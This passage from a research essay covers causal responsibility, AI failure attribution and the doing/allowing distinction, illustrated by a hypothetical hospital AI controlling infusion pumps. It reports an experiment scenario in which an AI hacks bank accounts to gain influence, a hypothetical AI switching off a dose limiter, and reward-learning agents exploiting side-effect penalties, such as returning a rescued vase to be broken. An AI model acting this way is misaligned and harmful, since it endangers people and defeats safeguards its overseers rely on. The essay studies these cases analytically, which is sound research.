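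The simulations also had to assume how chance events would have turned out after a different action, because the probabilities in a decision process do not determine this. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that the assumption can greatly affect which causes are found. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with the number of steps, so *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to look for causes.

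### When nobody is responsible, or several people are

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a salsa competition to define a responsibility gap, in which something goes wrong and no single agent is responsible. Ann, Bob and Charles enter as a team, and a woman and a man from each team must wear the same colour at the opening ceremony. The three forget to coordinate, arrive in red, white and blue, and are out of the competition.

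They count an agent as responsible for an outcome only if the agent had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. None of the three dancers had such an action. If several agents each had one, responsibility is diffused and each can blame the others, as when two factories pollute a river and the fish die only if both do.

The dancers can close the gap by choosing in turn, with each seeing the earlier choices, but the order matters.

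| Order of choosing | Responsible if the team fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody | Gap |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann | Neither |

Ann alone is responsible in the last row because she can match either man, while neither man can make sure that she does.

Taking turns does not always help. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses, and the prisoner later proves to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not overrule the board. Nobody is responsible, and the same would be true if the governor decided first and refused.

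These gaps arise partly from requiring a guarantee. The but-for test holds the other dancers' choices fixed, so any of the three could have saved the team by changing colour. Each is then a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, and the case becomes one of diffused responsibility instead of a gap. Similarly, if the board and the governor refuse clemency at the same time, each has degree 1/2 under Chockler and Halpern's score.

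Like those scores, Jiang and Naumov's definition has no term for duty. They describe a driver who brakes at a yellow light and is hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop. Under the definition, the driver is responsible for the collision because driving on would have avoided it.

A designer might want to check a decision procedure for gaps before using it. A procedure has no gaps if, for every bad outcome, some agent had an action that would have avoided it, whatever the later agents did. With 20 agents and two options each, there are about a million combinations of choices. Jiang and Naumov proved that when a formula describes the procedure, checking for gaps is complete for the complexity class Π₃. Checking for diffusion is complete for Π₂, one level lower in the standard ranking of difficulty. Checking that a procedure has neither fault is also Π₂-complete, so it is easier than checking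 for gaps alone.

### Shares that add up

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to a fixed total, so they are awkward for dividing a penalty or a bill. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) instead use the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a total among the members of a group. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every possible order of joining.

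In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. Neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have failed to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. To find how much a group of cars contributed to the crash, Mu and Najib keep that group's behaviour fixed and suppose that every other car acts in the way most likely to prevent the crash.

| Cars whose behaviour stays fixed | Lowest probability of a crash |
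|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

If car 1 joins first, it adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48, and if it joins second, it adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Its degree of responsibility is the average, 0.64. The same calculation gives car 2 a degree of 0.24. The two degrees add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided by both braking.

Car 2 gets the smaller share because braking would have helped it less. If it could always stop, its degree would be 0.6 and car 1's would be 0.4. The smaller share is fair if the ice was bad luck, but not if car 2's owner neglected the tyres. To hold the owner responsible, the modeler would have to include the earlier choice of tyres.

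The degrees also depend on the cars' strategies rather than on what happened. If car 1 brakes and car 2 does not, car 2's degree is 0.08 whether or not they collide. This makes the measure closer to Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which averages over possible situations, than to their degree of responsibility.

Mu and Najib also give a formal logic that lets designers state requirements about degrees of responsibility, which a program can then check. The memory needed for the check grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, although the time may grow much faster. Another procedure finds stable strategies for agents that weigh their rewards, such as a shorter journey, against the responsibility they might incur.

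### Finding the failure in a team of language models

These methods need a complete model of how the agents behave, but engineers who build teams of language-model agents usually have only a transcript. Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues had experts label, tests whether a program can identify the responsible agent and step from the transcript. The best methods in the original study found the labelled step in 25.5% of cases in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other.

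Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small language model for this purpose. To make training examples, they had another model propose a correction for each step of a failed run in turn, rerunning the task each time until a correction led to success. They also inserted errors into successful runs. The trained model only reads transcripts. It named the right agent in 64% to 70% of the Who&When cases and the right step in 21% to 43%, depending on the part of the benchmark and on whether it was also given the correct answer to the task.

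In one of their examples, a team had to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula in early 2024, and gave the wrong answer. An untrained model attributed the wrong answer to a programming error at step 6. The trained model traced the failure to step 2, where a web-browsing agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, although the evidence for this appeared only at step 11.

Accuracy figures like these are hard to interpret. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound, because a program can score well just by learning where mistakes usually occur. The labels are also uncertain. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 cases from Who&When and found the label doubtful in 14. GPT-5 named the labelled step 53% of the time in the other 15 cases, compared with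 7% in the doubtful ones.

In one doubtful case, a coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click on a button that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting that the button was missing. Both agents made a mistake, so a label that names only one is misleading.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 runs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing a program. The paper therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them. It also reports that when language models were asked several times, their range of answers matched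 the experts' views well. This agreement about what counts as a mistake does not show what would have happened without the mistake.

### Replaying a run with a change

One way to test a suspected cause is to change that step and run the task again. Ma and colleagues edit the coordinating agent's plan or instructions and let the team continue from there. The edits turned 18% and 28% of failed attempts into successes on two sets of tasks, and 49% on a third with different agent software. Several edits could each repair the same run, so there was often no single step to blame. A successful edit shows only that the team could still have succeeded at that point. It may have given the agents help they never had, without correcting any mistake.

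*Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failures, starts instead from successful runs. It replays the start of a run exactly, inserts an error and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs that then fail. The inserted error is meant to be a but-for cause of the failure. But language-model agents behave partly at random, so some of these runs might have failed without it.

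Repeating each run many times deals with this problem. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restart a coding agent from different points in a failed run and measure how often it succeeds from each. Let *V*<sub>*t*</sub> be the probability of success after step *t*, and *V*₀ the probability at the start. The share of responsibility for step *t* is:

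ρ<sub>*t*</sub> = (*V*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *V*<sub>*t*</sub>) / *V*₀

Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of success at the start, 50% after step 1, 10% after step 2 and 0% after step 3. The three steps' shares are then 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The shares always add up to 1 on a failed run, and a step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share.

Shen and colleagues made 15,576 restarts from 47 failed runs and asked four language models to find the first mistake in each transcript. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the measured chance of success fell most, and for 66% of the steps the models named, it did not fall at all. Two of the models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

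The figure of 7 in 188 partly reflects how these runs failed. In many of them, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, so no one step was decisive, and in most runs it was uncertain where the largest drop occurred. Using the measured chances of success to choose when to restart still raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a model had named lowered it. The study used coding agents working alone, so it does not show how well the method would divide responsibility within a team.

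This method is a but-for test with probabilities and, like other but-for tests, it handles preemption poorly. Suppose one agent deletes a file that the team needs, and a second agent would certainly have deleted it otherwise. The team's chance of success was already zero before the deletion, so the first agent's act does not lower it.

Shah proposed a method that can detect the first agent's contribution. Like Mu and Najib, Shah uses the Shapley value, but the "members" are steps of the run. The action at each step is either kept or drawn again from the agent that took it. The example assumes that the first agent would not delete the file if its action were drawn again.

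| Steps that keep their actual action | Is the file deleted? |
|---|---|
| Neither | Yes, by the second agent |
| First agent's deletion | Yes |
| Second agent's leaving the file alone | No |
| Both | Yes |

The deletion adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its score is the average, 1/2. The second agent's step scores −1/2. This method covers more than a but-for test because it includes the case where the second agent's behaviour stays fixed, as Halpern's 2015 definition holds Billy's miss fixed.

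Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes. In one, a failure occurred only if two steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave an irrelevant third step a score of about 0. Its reliability on real teams also depends on restoring each saved state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed the replay methods, including those of Shah and of Ma and colleagues, and found no reported measurements of how closely the restored runs matched the originals.

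### How people judge users, developers and AI systems

Courts often rely on common sense to choose among causes, so people's ordinary judgments may affect who pays for harm involving AI. Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. All five experiments used versions of the story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and participants rated each party from 0 to 100.

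The experiments covered misuse, where the user asks for the hacking, and misalignment, where the AI decides to hack on its own. In the most extreme version, the AI also set its own goal of gaining influence and hacked the accounts to pay for it. Participants rated the AI's causal role at 78, about the same as when the user had asked it to make money and it chose the method.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking.

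| Role | Average causal rating if human | Average causal rating if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the other to hack accounts | 82 | 56 |
| Hacks accounts as told | 84 | 62 |
| Asks the other only for money | 51 | 27 |
| Chooses to hack accounts | 93 | 80 |

Participants rated the human higher in every role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, so it seems to be carrying out an instruction that a human could have refused. The but-for test does not explain the difference, because when the AI told the human to hack the accounts, participants again thought the loss would have been about as likely without the human as without the AI.

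Another experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company found in testing that its system could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, it released the system without running the tests. Participants judged the company to be a major cause in both versions, to about the same degree. This is weak evidence about whether people judge acts and omissions differently, because the company released the system in both versions and the user's instructions also differed.

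Mentioning the company lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. Dividing the AI into two parts had a similar effect. When a language model planned the hacking and a separate tool carried it out, the rating of a user who had asked only for money fell from 51 to 25, although the user did the same thing in both cases. People's judgments, like the degree of responsibility, seem to depend on how someone divides the situation into parts. But the two ratings come from separate groups of participants, and all five experiments used the same kind of crime.

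### How language models judge responsibility

If people ask language models who is to blame for an accident or a quarrel, it matters whether the answers resemble human judgments. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions in English and Chinese, some from scenarios based on psychological research and others from disputes described on Reddit.

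In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general does not know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows but chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the strike. The model must rate each person's responsibility as high, medium, low or none, then rate their blame on the same scale.

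The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the human labels 58% of the time. Guessing at random among four options would give 25%. Most models did better on responsibility than on blame, and larger open models generally did better than smaller ones.

Two psychology experts supplied the human labels, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which both agreed. The scores therefore measure agreement with two specialists on relatively clear cases. They do not show whether a model can apply a formal definition, which might give a different answer from the experts'. Under the but-for test, for instance, the general's order is a cause of the injuries regardless of what the general knew.

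Yu and colleagues also used simple classifiers to find where five small open models represented facts such as whether a person had acted intentionally. They then altered those representations to see how the answers changed. Strengthening the representation of intention or obligation raised the level of responsibility or blame in those answers most consistently, as psychological theories predict.

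## 2018–2026: Can the definitions separate causing harm from allowing it?

Imagine that a hospital gives an AI system control of its infusion pumps, which drip drugs into patients' veins, and that a patient then dies of an overdose. This invented example has three versions:

- A: A nurse sets the right dose, and the system raises it to a lethal one.
- B: A nurse sets a lethal dose by mistake. The system could block it but does nothing.
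- C: A nurse sets a lethal dose by mistake. A separate limiter would have blocked it, but the system has switched the limiter off.

Most people would say that the system killed the patient in A and let the patient die in B. C is harder to classify because it resembles removing a net from under someone who is falling.

### Three deaths with the same equations

Let *D* be 1 if the patient dies and *N* be 1 if the nurse sets a lethal dose. Let *S* be 1 if the system raises the dose, *K* be 1 if it blocks the nurse's dose, and *L* be 1 if it leaves the limiter on.

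| Case | Equation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | *D* = *S* | *S* = 1 |
| B | *D* = min(*N*, 1 − *K*) | *N* = 1, *K* = 0 |
| C | *D* = min(*N*, 1 − *L*) | *N* = 1, *L* = 0 |

If we rename *L* as *K*, B and C have the same equation and context. In both, the patient dies if the nurse errs and nothing blocks the dose.

A looks different only because its model leaves out background conditions, such as whether the drug bag held enough of the drug. If a variable *F* is 1 when the bag held enough, the equation for A becomes *D* = min(*F*, *S*). As with the unwatered flowers, B can be written in the same form. If *G* is 1 when the system fails to block the dose, its equation is *D* = min(*N*, *G*). The equations and the context alone therefore cannot distinguish any of the three cases from the others.

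### What each definition concludes

Setting *S* to 0, *K* to 1 or *L* to 1 saves the patient, so the system's behaviour is a but-for cause of the death in every case. Nothing else has to change first, so its degree of responsibility is always 1.

Calculating counterfactual harm requires a default action. Let the patient's utility be 1 if alive and 0 if dead. If the default is to do nothing, the patient would have lived in A and C, so the harm is 1 in both. In B, the system did nothing, which is the default, so the harm is 0. If the default is to keep lethal doses from patients, the harm is 1 in all three cases.

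The verdict is also the same each time if the default utility is "patient alive". The system's behaviour counts as strict harm because the patient fell below that level and the system had an alternative that would have prevented this and would not have turned out worse.

A normality ordering works much like a default action. The system's behaviour in B counts as a cause only if a situation in which it blocks the dose is at least as normal as what happened. This condition is met if the system's job is to block lethal doses, but not if it normally does nothing.

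Path-specific harm depends on how the system's behaviour affected the patient. Let *Q* be 1 if something blocks a lethal dose. In B, *Q* = min(*N*, *K*) and *D* = min(*N*, 1 − *Q*), and C has the same equations with *L* in place of *K*. An analyst who excludes every route through *Q* finds no harm in B or C, but still finds harm in A because the system acted on the dose itself.

McDonald's rule about intermediate variables also requires *Q*, because the death depends on the nurse's error both directly and through *Q*. Adding *Q* does not change which events are causes, since the patient still lives if *K* or *L* is set to 1. McDonald did not intend the rule to solve the problem of omissions.

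| Test | A: raises the dose | B: does not block it | C: switches off the limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm, if the default is to do nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harm, if the default is to keep lethal doses from patients | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Default utility of "patient alive" | Strict harm | Strict harm | Strict harm |
| Normality, if doing nothing is normal | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
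| Normality, if stopping lethal doses is normal | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Path-specific harm, excluding routes through a barrier | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra variable for a blocked dose | Cause | Cause | Cause |

The verdicts differ only where someone has added a default, a ranking or a choice of routes to the equations. Even with a default of doing nothing, the verdict can depend on how the limiter is wired. Suppose the limiter stays on only while it receives a signal from the system every second, and in C the system stops sending the signal. Doing nothing now switches the limiter off, so the harm in C falls from 1 to 0. A manufacturer could therefore get the milder verdict by rewiring the limiter, without making any patient safer.

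### Counting the system's options

Under Bennett's test, an agent causes harm rather than allowing it if most of the agent's options would have avoided the harm. The test does not require anyone to say which option counts as doing nothing, but it does need more than two options. When the system has only two, exactly half of them avoid the death, so even A counts as allowing harm.

Suppose the system has ten options in each case, such as writing a report, dimming a screen or raising the dose. Let *r* be the share of options that lead to the patient's death, given what everyone else actually did. The system does harm if *r* is below 1/2.

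| Case | Options that lead to death | *r* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only raising the dose | 1/10 | Doing |
| B | All except blocking the dose | 9/10 | Allowing |
| C | Only switching off the limiter | 1/10 | Doing |

The count separates B from C because renaming the options cannot change how many of them are fatal.

However, the verdicts depend on how we list the options. Suppose the system in B could have blocked the dose in nine ways, such as closing a valve or cutting the pump's power. Only one of its ten options would then be fatal, and the verdict would change to doing harm. Now suppose the system in C had nine harmless options and ten commands that would each switch off the limiter. Then 10 of its 19 options would be fatal, and the verdict would change to allowing harm. Software has no obvious unit for counting options. A language model, for example, can word the same command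 in many ways.

If we instead weighted each option by how likely the system was to choose it, systems that were more likely to choose the harmful option would get milder verdicts. For example, a system that switched off the limiter 90% of the time would have an *r* of 0.9 and would count as only allowing harm.

The best-known objection concerns cases in which staying still leads to the harm. In Quinn's example, a bomb explodes unless a man moves, and keeping still counts as doing harm under Bennett's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the reverse case, in which a motion detector sets off the bomb if the man moves at all. Waving an arm then counts as allowing the death, because almost everything else he could do would also be fatal.

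Bennett replied that people are used to situations in which staying still leaves most things unchanged, so they wrongly assume that staying still can only allow harm. In his example, a man finds himself sitting on the chest of a woman who will suffocate unless he moves. Most people would say that he kills her if he stays there. The example shows that staying still can do harm, but it does not help with the motion detector case.

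Frances Howard-Snyder raised a different problem with a story about two assassins. One shoots the victim, while the other waits to shoot if the first hesitates. The first could have saved the victim only by shooting the other assassin. Most of his options would therefore have led to the death, so by the count, he merely allowed it.

The same could happen in A. Suppose a second AI system will give the overdose if the first does not, and only one of the first system's ten options would shut the second one down. Nine options are then fatal, including the one the first system chose. Halpern's 2015 definition lets us correct the count by holding fixed that the second system did not act. Only raising the dose is then fatal, so *r* falls back to 1/10. This solves the problem of the backup, but not the problem of listing options.

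### Penalties for side effects

Another way to avoid listing options is to ask what would have happened without the agent. If the hospital's system had not been there, the patient would have lived in A and C but died in B. This test gives the same verdicts as a default of doing nothing.

Shelly Kagan objected with a story about a prince who squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses, and the prince starves. If the king had never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and lived, but the king surely only let him die. Similarly, suppose that when the hospital bought the AI system, it dismissed the pharmacist who used to check every dose. If the system had never existed, the pharmacist would have caught the nurse's mistake, so B becomes a case of doing harm. This verdict seems less strange than the one about the king, because the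 system had taken over the pharmacist's job.

Alan Donagan's version depends only on what would have happened if the agent had not acted at that moment. Under it, B is again a case of allowing harm, whether or not the hospital once had a pharmacist.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards, face the same choice when they try to prevent side effects. A robot that earns a reward for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase, because nobody thought to include the vase in the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

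*r*(*s*, *a*) − β × *d*(*s*₁; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *s*₁ is the state that results, and *s*′ is a baseline state. The function *d* measures how far *s*₁ is from *s*′, and β scales the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues measure the distance by how many possible states the agent can no longer reach:

*d* = (1/|*𝒮*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*₁; *x*), 0), summed over all states *x*

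In this formula, |*𝒮*| is the number of states and *R*(*s*′; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s*′ to *x*. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can reach *x* and 0 if it cannot. Suppose two vases can each be intact or broken, giving four states. The agent can reach all four while both vases are intact, two after one breaks, and one after both break. The penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. A penalty only for being unable to return to the baseline would be 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

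Like the formula for counterfactual harm, this one subtracts the actual value from the value that would have occurred otherwise and counts gains as zero. The baseline has the same role as the default action and determines whether the agent is penalised for letting things happen.

One baseline is the starting state. The hospital's patient was alive at the start, so the penalty applies in all three cases, including B. This seems right for a lethal mistake, but this baseline also penalizes changes that people want. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi, but with this baseline it took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it. A hospital system with the same penalty might interfere with an appendectomy because the removal is irreversible.

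With an inaction baseline, the agent compares the present with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the beginning. The hospital system is then penalized in A and C but not in B. In the sushi test, the agent no longer interfered. But this baseline failed another test, where the agent was rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counted as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent earned the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A hospital system rewarded for blocking an overdose could likewise have a reason to give the overdose afterwards.

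Turner and colleagues proposed a stepwise baseline that prevents this by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing *instead of its last action*. The agent is then penalized for each change only once. To include delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues simulate what follows from both states if the agent does nothing from then on. The hospital system would therefore be penalized when it switched off the limiter, before the nurse made the mistake, provided the simulation predicted the mistake. This baseline passed both the sushi and the vase tests. The tests used tiny grid worlds and a perfect simulator of inaction, and Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is impractical for anything more complex.

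They also point out that doing nothing can be disastrous. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. The limiter that needs a signal every second causes the same problem, because the system receives no penalty for letting it switch off.

A stepwise baseline also gives the agent no reason to correct its own mistakes. Suppose the hospital system raises a dose by accident and detects the error a minute later. It has already been penalized for the change, and doing nothing adds no further penalty. If the penalty covers gains as well as losses, stopping the drug would add to it. The philosopher Jason Hanna discusses a similar case in which someone who poisoned a teapot in the morning can still warn the person who will drink from it. Hanna argues that the poisoner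 must give the warning even if that means leaving five strangers to drown. Letting one's own earlier act kill someone therefore seems worse than ordinary allowing, but a stepwise baseline treats the two alike.

With a large enough β, the agent may do almost nothing. In 2021, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raised a similar worry about people. Almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, perhaps we should do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replied that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour raises someone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand.

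### "Cause", "enable" and "let"

Ordinary English has more than two categories for these cases. We can say that the system caused the overdose, enabled it, let it happen or failed to prevent it. Several researchers have defined these verbs with causal models.

In *A causal model theory of the meaning of cause, enable, and prevent* (2009), Sloman, Barbey and Hotaling propose that "X causes Y" means only that the speaker's causal model has a link from X to Y. "X enables Y" also requires that X be necessary for Y and that Y have another cause. On this account, the system caused the death in A but enabled it in B and C, where the nurse's mistake was the other cause. The verdict on A changes, though, if the model includes the contents of the drug bag, because the system then enabled that death too.

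Beller and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Causation, Meaning, and Communication*, use three tests instead:

- Whether: would the outcome have been different without X?
- How: would a small change to X have changed exactly when or where the outcome happened?
- Sufficient: would X have made the difference if the other possible causes had been absent?

X enabled the outcome if it passes the first or the last test. X must also pass the "how" test to have caused the outcome. People are more willing to say "caused" if X was moving and was the only thing to touch the affected object.

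All three hospital cases pass the "whether" test. In A, a slightly different dose would have changed the time of death, so the system caused it. In B, the system only enabled the death, because not blocking a dose has no details to vary. In C, it also only enabled the death, because switching off the limiter a moment earlier would have changed nothing. But the verdict on C depends on how the limiter works. If it reduced high doses to a maximum and the system raised that maximum, a slightly higher maximum would have let in more of the drug, so the system would have caused the death.

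Beller and Gerstenberg tested their model on 62 people, who watched 30 videos of colliding balls and chose the best of four descriptions for each. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the share of people who chose each description. The correlation fell to 0.75 without the assumption that speakers choose the most informative true description. In the video most like C, one ball knocks a box out of another ball's path, and most participants said that it "enabled" the other ball to go through a gate.

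Fifty people rated versions of "Turning off the life support ___ the patient's death" and found only "caused" acceptable. This result seems to contradict the one from the video, since life support is also a barrier to harm. But participants were judging whether the sentence was acceptable English, and Beller and Gerstenberg note that "enabled" often suggests an outcome somebody wanted.

Their experiments also suggest that "enabled" does not exclude "caused". On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average of 4.75 to sentences claiming that something enabled an outcome but did not cause it, and 2.98 to sentences claiming that something caused an outcome but did not enable it. Listeners usually infer from "enabled" that "caused" would be too strong. A company that reports that its system "enabled" an overdose may therefore lead readers to think that the system did not cause it, without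 saying so.

*A Semantics for Causing, Enabling, and Preventing Verbs Using Structural Causal Models*, by Cao, Geiger and colleagues, defines these verbs by how an event affects what an agent does or can do. An event *causes* an agent to bring about an outcome if it leads the agent to take the actions that produce the outcome. It *enables* the agent if the agent can bring about the outcome but could not have done so under some alternative to the event. It *prevents* the agent if the agent cannot bring about the outcome but could have done so under some alternative.

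If the hospital system had blocked the dose in B, or left the limiter on in C, the nurse could not have given the overdose. Both cases therefore meet the definition of enabling, which Cao and colleagues also use as the core meaning of "let" and "allow". A does not meet it, because the system gives the overdose itself. If the system had shown a false reading that led the nurse to set the lethal dose, it would have caused the nurse to do so.

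To test the definitions, they showed 72 people videos of a farmer walking towards an apple or a banana while a wizard could add or remove a rock that blocked the way to the apple. Participants almost never accepted a verb when its definition was not met, but they did not always accept it when the definition was met. They accepted "enabled" both when the rock disappeared and when there had never been one. These situations correspond to C and B, but the test sentences described the rock's disappearance or absence, not what the wizard did or failed to do. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would describe the wizard's behaviour in the same way.

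These verb accounts group C with B, while a default of doing nothing groups C with A. *Causing is Achieving* (2023) gives a definition that may separate C from B in another way. One way for an event to *allow* another is to end a state that would have prevented the other. Switching off the limiter clearly meets this definition. Not blocking a dose can meet it only if doing nothing counts as an event.

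Programs for machine ethics face a similar difficulty. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) presents a program that finds causes among the events that occurred, but leaves the relation "prevent" for future work, while acknowledging that whether an agent could have prevented a harm matters when judging the agent. Without that relation, such a program could be used to condemn the system in A but would be of little help in judging B.

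### Whether the line can be formalised

Colombo comes closest to formally defining the distinction, using Hitchcock's idea of a self-contained network. Each variable has a default value. Roughly, the network linking an agent's behaviour to an outcome is self-contained if the outcome takes its default value whenever the behaviour does, while everything outside the network keeps its actual value. An agent does harm if the outcome depends on its behaviour within a self-contained network, and allows harm if the network is not self-contained.

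Suppose that by default the patient is alive and the system is inactive. In A and C, inactivity leaves the patient alive, so both networks are self-contained and the system does harm. In B, the nurse's mistake kills the patient even if the system is inactive, so the network is not self-contained and the system allows harm. The results for A and B match ordinary judgment, and the result for C is plausible.

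The verdicts change with the defaults. If the system's default is to block lethal doses, it does harm in B. If the hospital routinely switches off the limiter for patients who need high doses, it only allows harm in C. Colombo accepts this because people's views of the default depend on what they expect to happen and what they think should happen. When those expectations conflict, there may be no fact about whether an agent did harm or allowed it.

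Philosophers who write about removing barriers rely on similar details. Jeff McMahan counts removing a barrier as allowing harm only if the agent provided the barrier and it either needed the agent's continued effort or was not yet working. The limiter in C belongs to someone else and stays on by itself, so switching it off counts as doing harm. If the AI system had set the limit itself and had to keep renewing it, letting it lapse could count as allowing harm. The equation for the patient's death would be the same in both versions.

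Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put cases like C in a third category, enabling harm. They argue that an agent should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. This category fits the verb "enabled", but we still need a way to tell C from A. Schaffer points out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing a barrier. Some infusion lines work in a similar way, with a clamp holding back a drug that would otherwise flow down from a hanging bag. If the system in A gave the overdose by opening such a clamp, it too removed a barrier.

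A sceptic could conclude that the formal tools only restate a distinction people have already made, because the tools separate B from C only after someone decides what counts as doing nothing, which situations are normal, which routes matter or how to list the options. Moral judgments may already influence those decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cushman and colleagues found in 2008 that people's moral views affect whether they classify behaviour as doing or allowing. If so, it would be circular to condemn an AI system for doing harm rather than allowing it, since people classify its behaviour as doing harm partly because they condemn it.

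The sceptic is right that causal structure alone does not separate causing harm from allowing it, since B and C have matching equations. The models are still useful because people can use them to find which assumption they disagree about. Suppose the hospital says that the system killed the patient in C, and the manufacturer says it only allowed the death. They can agree on the equation and on what would have saved the patient. That leaves narrower questions, such as whether the limiter was supposed to be on, who was responsible for it, and whether it needed a signal from the system. People can answer these from contracts and technical records without first deciding whether the system "killed" anyone.

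Some of the moral reasons for the distinction may also apply differently to machines. Kamm argues that prohibitions based on the victim's moral status could bind a machine just as they bind a person, while reasons based on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine that has no experiences. A nurse who has worked for twelve hours could have some excuse for not checking one more dose, but that excuse does not apply to a system that can check every dose with almost no effort. Woollard argues that how the distinction applies to the people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that society has not yet established.

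A hospital could establish some of these norms before an accident by writing the default into its contract. The contract would need to describe the result the hospital wants rather than the signals the system sends. For example, a rule that the system must keep the limiter on whenever a pump is running would cover both a limiter that switches off on command and one that switches off when the signals stop. A ban on sending the switch-off command would apply only to the first design.
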